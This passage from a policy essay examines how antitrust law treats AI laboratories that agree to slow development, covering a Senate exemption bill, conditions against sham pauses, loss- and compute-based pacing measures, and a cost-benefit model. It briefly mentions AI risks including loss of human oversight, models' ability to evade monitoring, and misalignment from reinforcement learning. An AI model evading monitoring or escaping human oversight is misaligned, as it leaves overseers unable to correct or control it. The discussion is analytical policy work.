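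In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, asked for safe harbours covering joint AI research, data centres, safety testing and some sharing of information. He worries that companies will give up useful projects for fear of a lawsuit. But he would exclude "naked agreements on price, output, wages, or customer allocation", so the safe harbours probably wouldn't cover a coordinated slowdown.

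The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, wants a safe harbour specifically for AI safety and security, and quotes Abbott's exclusions with approval. It points out that the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity deals with technical data such as IP addresses, but laboratories also need to warn one another about jailbreaks and corrupted training data. Abbott and the Institute both make a good case for shared tests and warnings, but neither asks for permission for laboratories to slow down.

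Laboratories could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan. The department normally publishes these letters, so customers would know about the plan. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that officials could encourage laboratories to apply. But neither a letter nor new guidelines would stop private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers in Buist, from suing.

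For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires a slower rollout. Most opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. One warned that technology could soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas officials can easily change their guidance.

The survey is limited evidence of what antitrust experts think, because the Chamber chose the participants and quoted them anonymously. The survey also offered "an exemption or guidance" as a single option, though many participants wanted only guidance. One participant noted that the Professional Engineers decision may prevent officials from weighing safety against lost competition. If that is right, Congress could make a slowdown lawful by changing the statute, but officials couldn't do so through guidance, because they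 can't overrule the Supreme Court.

### An exemption

One of Felstead's proposals would amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the 1993 successor to the 1984 law on joint research. The Act keeps the earlier law's protections for qualifying ventures, such as limiting their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict how participants market or distribute their products. Felstead would add an exception for pauses that demonstrably reduce a risk, if the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review.

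In the earlier example of ten million subscribers who each lose $36, this would cut the possible damages from $1.08 billion to $360 million. But the laboratories would still have to win under the rule of reason, and the engineers' safety defence failed under that test.

Felstead's other model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. In May 2025 the Law Reform Institute drafted a similar exemption for AI, which covered information and assistance but didn't mention delay.

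The Senate bill goes further because it also covers slowdowns. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Under section 3 of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could agree on "delaying or otherwise limiting" the development, training or release of AI. The bill's official title mentions only "the sharing of artificial intelligence frontier model risks". In an endorsement published by Senator Banks's office (2026), a Google executive welcomed the bill as a way to share threat intelligence and work on standards.

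The companies' sole purpose would have to be reducing one of six kinds of risk. These include help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human oversight, and AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to such harms. Before starting, the companies would have to notify the head of the Antitrust Division in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the delay. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and solely for that purpose.

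The word "exclusive" allows for other purposes only if they are insubstantial, and that test could be hard to apply. Any laboratory that joins a slowdown also faces less pressure from its rivals. A strict judge might count that benefit as a second purpose and refuse the exemption to nearly everyone, while a lenient one might accept any company's word that it slowed down for safety.

The bill doesn't require the companies to wait for approval, set an end date or continue their safety research. Its explicit ban on price fixing applies only to the part on sharing information, though companies that used a delay to fix prices would presumably fail the exclusive-purpose test. Officials would have to keep the notice secret, so customers might not know an agreement existed.

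The Attorney General could ask a court to stop even a sincere delay by showing that it would probably increase the covered risks overall. The government could argue, for example, that the delay would let a less careful foreign laboratory take the lead. Such cases would bring the central question of differential technological development into American antitrust law.

An earlier version gave officials more control. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta proposed in June, companies would have notified both the Justice Department and the FTC. They would have lost the exemption if either agency decided they were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Officials usually consider a joint delay anticompetitive, so laboratories couldn't have relied on that exemption for long. The Senate version gives laboratories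 more certainty but protects their customers less.

Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse, and would structure safety talks among the companies until "real leadership arrives in Washington". The smog case partly supports their suspicion, since the carmakers' joint work also looked like cooperation for the public good. That history is a good reason to reject a broad exemption, but a narrow one with outside supervision would be harder to abuse.

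### A law that orders the delay

Congress could instead require every developer to stop when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Such a law would avoid the antitrust problem and would also bind any American laboratory that refused to join a voluntary pause. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), members of both chambers proposed requiring testing before deployment and the ability to shut down the most powerful systems.

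A law that requires tests can also keep out unwelcome rivals. If the tests cost $20 million, a laboratory with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue spends 20 percent. Large laboratories may lobby for expensive tests for that reason. The government could reduce the problem by paying for the tests, or by requiring them only for models above a certain capability.

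### Five conditions

Suppose laboratories A and B have each finished a better model but would earn more by selling their old ones for another year. They announce that the new models might help hackers and agree to wait. The table tests five possible conditions against this sham and against the American and German carmakers' agreements on exhaust.

| Condition | The carmakers | A and B's sham | Does the Senate bill require it? |
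|---|---|---|---|
| The companies name a specific dangerous capability | Fail, because cleaner exhaust wasn't a danger | Pass if "might help hackers" is specific enough, but may fail if they need a test result | Partly, since the notice must describe a specific risk |
| An outsider decides when the delay starts and ends | Fail, because they decided privately | Fail, unless they can choose a friendly tester | No |
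| The delay has an end date | Probably fail, since the alleged conduct lasted 16 years in the US case and five in the German one | Pass, because they need only a year | No |
| Safety research continues | Fail, because they held back the protection itself | Fail if they cut it, but they could relabel ordinary work as safety research | No |
| The companies don't discuss prices or customers | Could pass, because neither case depended on such talks | Pass, because they profit without discussing prices | Explicitly only for information sharing |

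The first and fourth conditions would have been enough to reject the carmakers' agreements. They are less useful against A and B, who can point to a plausible danger and keep some safety researchers at work. The outside judge matters most in this case, because A and B would have no reason to wait if an independent tester found that the new models gave hackers no more help than the old ones.

The tester would also have to be independent of the laboratories' competitors, because a rival could otherwise use a strict test to keep A's model off the market. The government could choose the tester, publish the test in advance, and let any developer resume work as soon as its model passed.

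An end date limits the damage from a sham agreement, though it doesn't reveal the sham. In the earlier subscription example, ending the agreement after six months instead of a year would cut each subscriber's loss from $36 to $9. Any extension should require a new test result, since A and B could otherwise keep renewing the agreement.

The ban on discussing prices would have caught the truck makers, who coordinated list prices as well as technology. It would do little against two laboratories that agreed only on a release date. Officials could make such a sham less profitable by requiring the laboratories to credit subscribers for the delay.

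### Can anyone measure pace?

An outside judge could test a technology for a dangerous capability, but would find it harder to check that a whole industry had slowed to an agreed rate.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

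loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to each actual next word)

A model that always gave the actual next word a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, would be 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. (Real models predict pieces of words.)

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published the company's own loss curve. He values loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to his figures, reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

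The difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3 had about the same loss as GPT-4o, which scored only 127. Anthropic's best models were gaining about 13.6 points a year on its index, according to a company statement quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the Mythos*. At that rate, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal more than a year and a half of progress, and a limit on loss would have missed nearly all of it.

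Kaplan's second drawback is that a laboratory could make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that developers could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared. They still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing and could form part of a larger system.

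The third drawback is that laboratories would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. A badly chosen limit could therefore make AI more dangerous while appearing to slow it down. Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

A broader capability index would measure the gains from reinforcement learning, but imprecisely. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a likely range from 151.5 to 158.4. If Epoch's points are comparable to Anthropic's, that 6.9-point range covers about six months of progress at 13.6 points a year. An auditor would struggle to tell from one such score whether a laboratory had kept to a three-month delay.

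Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI on which every point marks the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius marks the same rise in temperature. An agreement to progress "half as fast" therefore has no clear meaning, and laboratories could dispute whether they had broken it.

Auditors could measure computing power instead. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log how it uses its chips, publish the totals, and let an outside auditor check them. In one of the paper's examples, a slowdown cuts the share of computing power spent on improving capabilities from 66 percent to 20 percent, and more than half goes to serving customers. That shift has an advantage for competition, because customers might get faster service or higher usage limits while they wait for better models.

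Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a laboratory's total computing power, a laboratory that reported using 20 percent on capabilities might be using 26 percent, nearly a third more than it claimed, but an auditor would still notice if it were using 66 percent.

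Auditors would also have to decide which research improves capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather restrict some harmless work than let useful capability research escape the limit. A court that allowed only necessary restrictions might instead let some capability research through to avoid restricting harmless work. The paper's definition does leave room for some safety research, which a justified delay needs.

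METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge evidence, even with unusual access. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A judge could order companies to disclose such evidence under seal, but customers would have to trust the judge's reading of it.

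Current measurements can probably detect a large shift in how a laboratory uses its chips, but they aren't good enough to enforce a precise limit on how fast capabilities improve. A pause tied to a failed test for one dangerous capability would be easier to supervise.

### Which mistake is worse?

Officials will sometimes mistakenly approve a sham slowdown or forbid one that would have prevented a disaster. Abbott worries most about forbidding useful cooperation, because the products it would have created never appear. Mistakenly approving a slowdown also deprives people of better products.

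Suppose half of all proposed one-year slowdowns are shams, and make these assumptions:

- A justified slowdown costs customers $50 billion.
- A sham costs them $100 billion, because the companies also raise prices, and it makes nobody safer.
- Without a slowdown, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, that is a loss of $10 trillion.
- A justified slowdown reduces that probability by a fifth.

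In billions of dollars, a justified slowdown is worth 0.2 × p × 10,000 − 50, or 2,000p − 50. Allowing all the proposals is better than forbidding them all when this exceeds the cost of a sham:

2,000p − 50 > 100, so p > 7.5 percent

If officials could recognize every sham, the threshold would be only 2.5 percent. More generally, let q be the share of shams, L the cost of a justified slowdown, S the cost of a sham, r the fraction by which a justified slowdown reduces the probability of catastrophe, and D the damage. The threshold is:

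p = [L + S × q/(1 − q)] / (r × D)

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Probability above which allowing slowdowns is better |
|---|---|
| As above | 7.5% |
| A fifth of proposals are shams | 3.75% |
| Four fifths are shams | 22.5% |
| A sham costs $300 billion | 17.5% |
| A justified slowdown reduces the probability by a twentieth | 30% |
| A justified slowdown reduces it by half | 3% |
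| The catastrophe kills all 340 million Americans | 0.022%, or about 1 in 4,500 |

Now suppose the conditions described earlier block 80 percent of shams but also 20 percent of justified slowdowns. Of 100 proposals, officials would allow 40 justified slowdowns and 10 shams. That is better than forbidding everything if p is above 3.75 percent. Allowing the blocked proposals as well would add 10 justified slowdowns and 40 shams, which is worthwhile only if:

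10 × (2,000p − 50) > 40 × 100, so p > 22.5 percent

On these assumptions, an exemption with conditions is the best choice when the probability of catastrophe is between 3.75 and 22.5 percent. Below that range officials should forbid slowdowns, and above it they should allow them without conditions. In practice a generous exemption would probably attract more shams, which is another reason to keep the conditions.

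The size of the catastrophe matters more than anything else in the table. If it would kill every American, the threshold would be only about 1 in 1,500, even if four fifths of proposals were shams. Someone who takes extinction seriously could therefore accept many shams to get a few real slowdowns, while someone who expects at most a smaller disaster might reasonably want a ban.

All these thresholds hold only if a sincere slowdown makes people safer. If it let a less careful laboratory take the lead, r would be negative, and a higher probability of catastrophe would strengthen the case for forbidding the slowdown.
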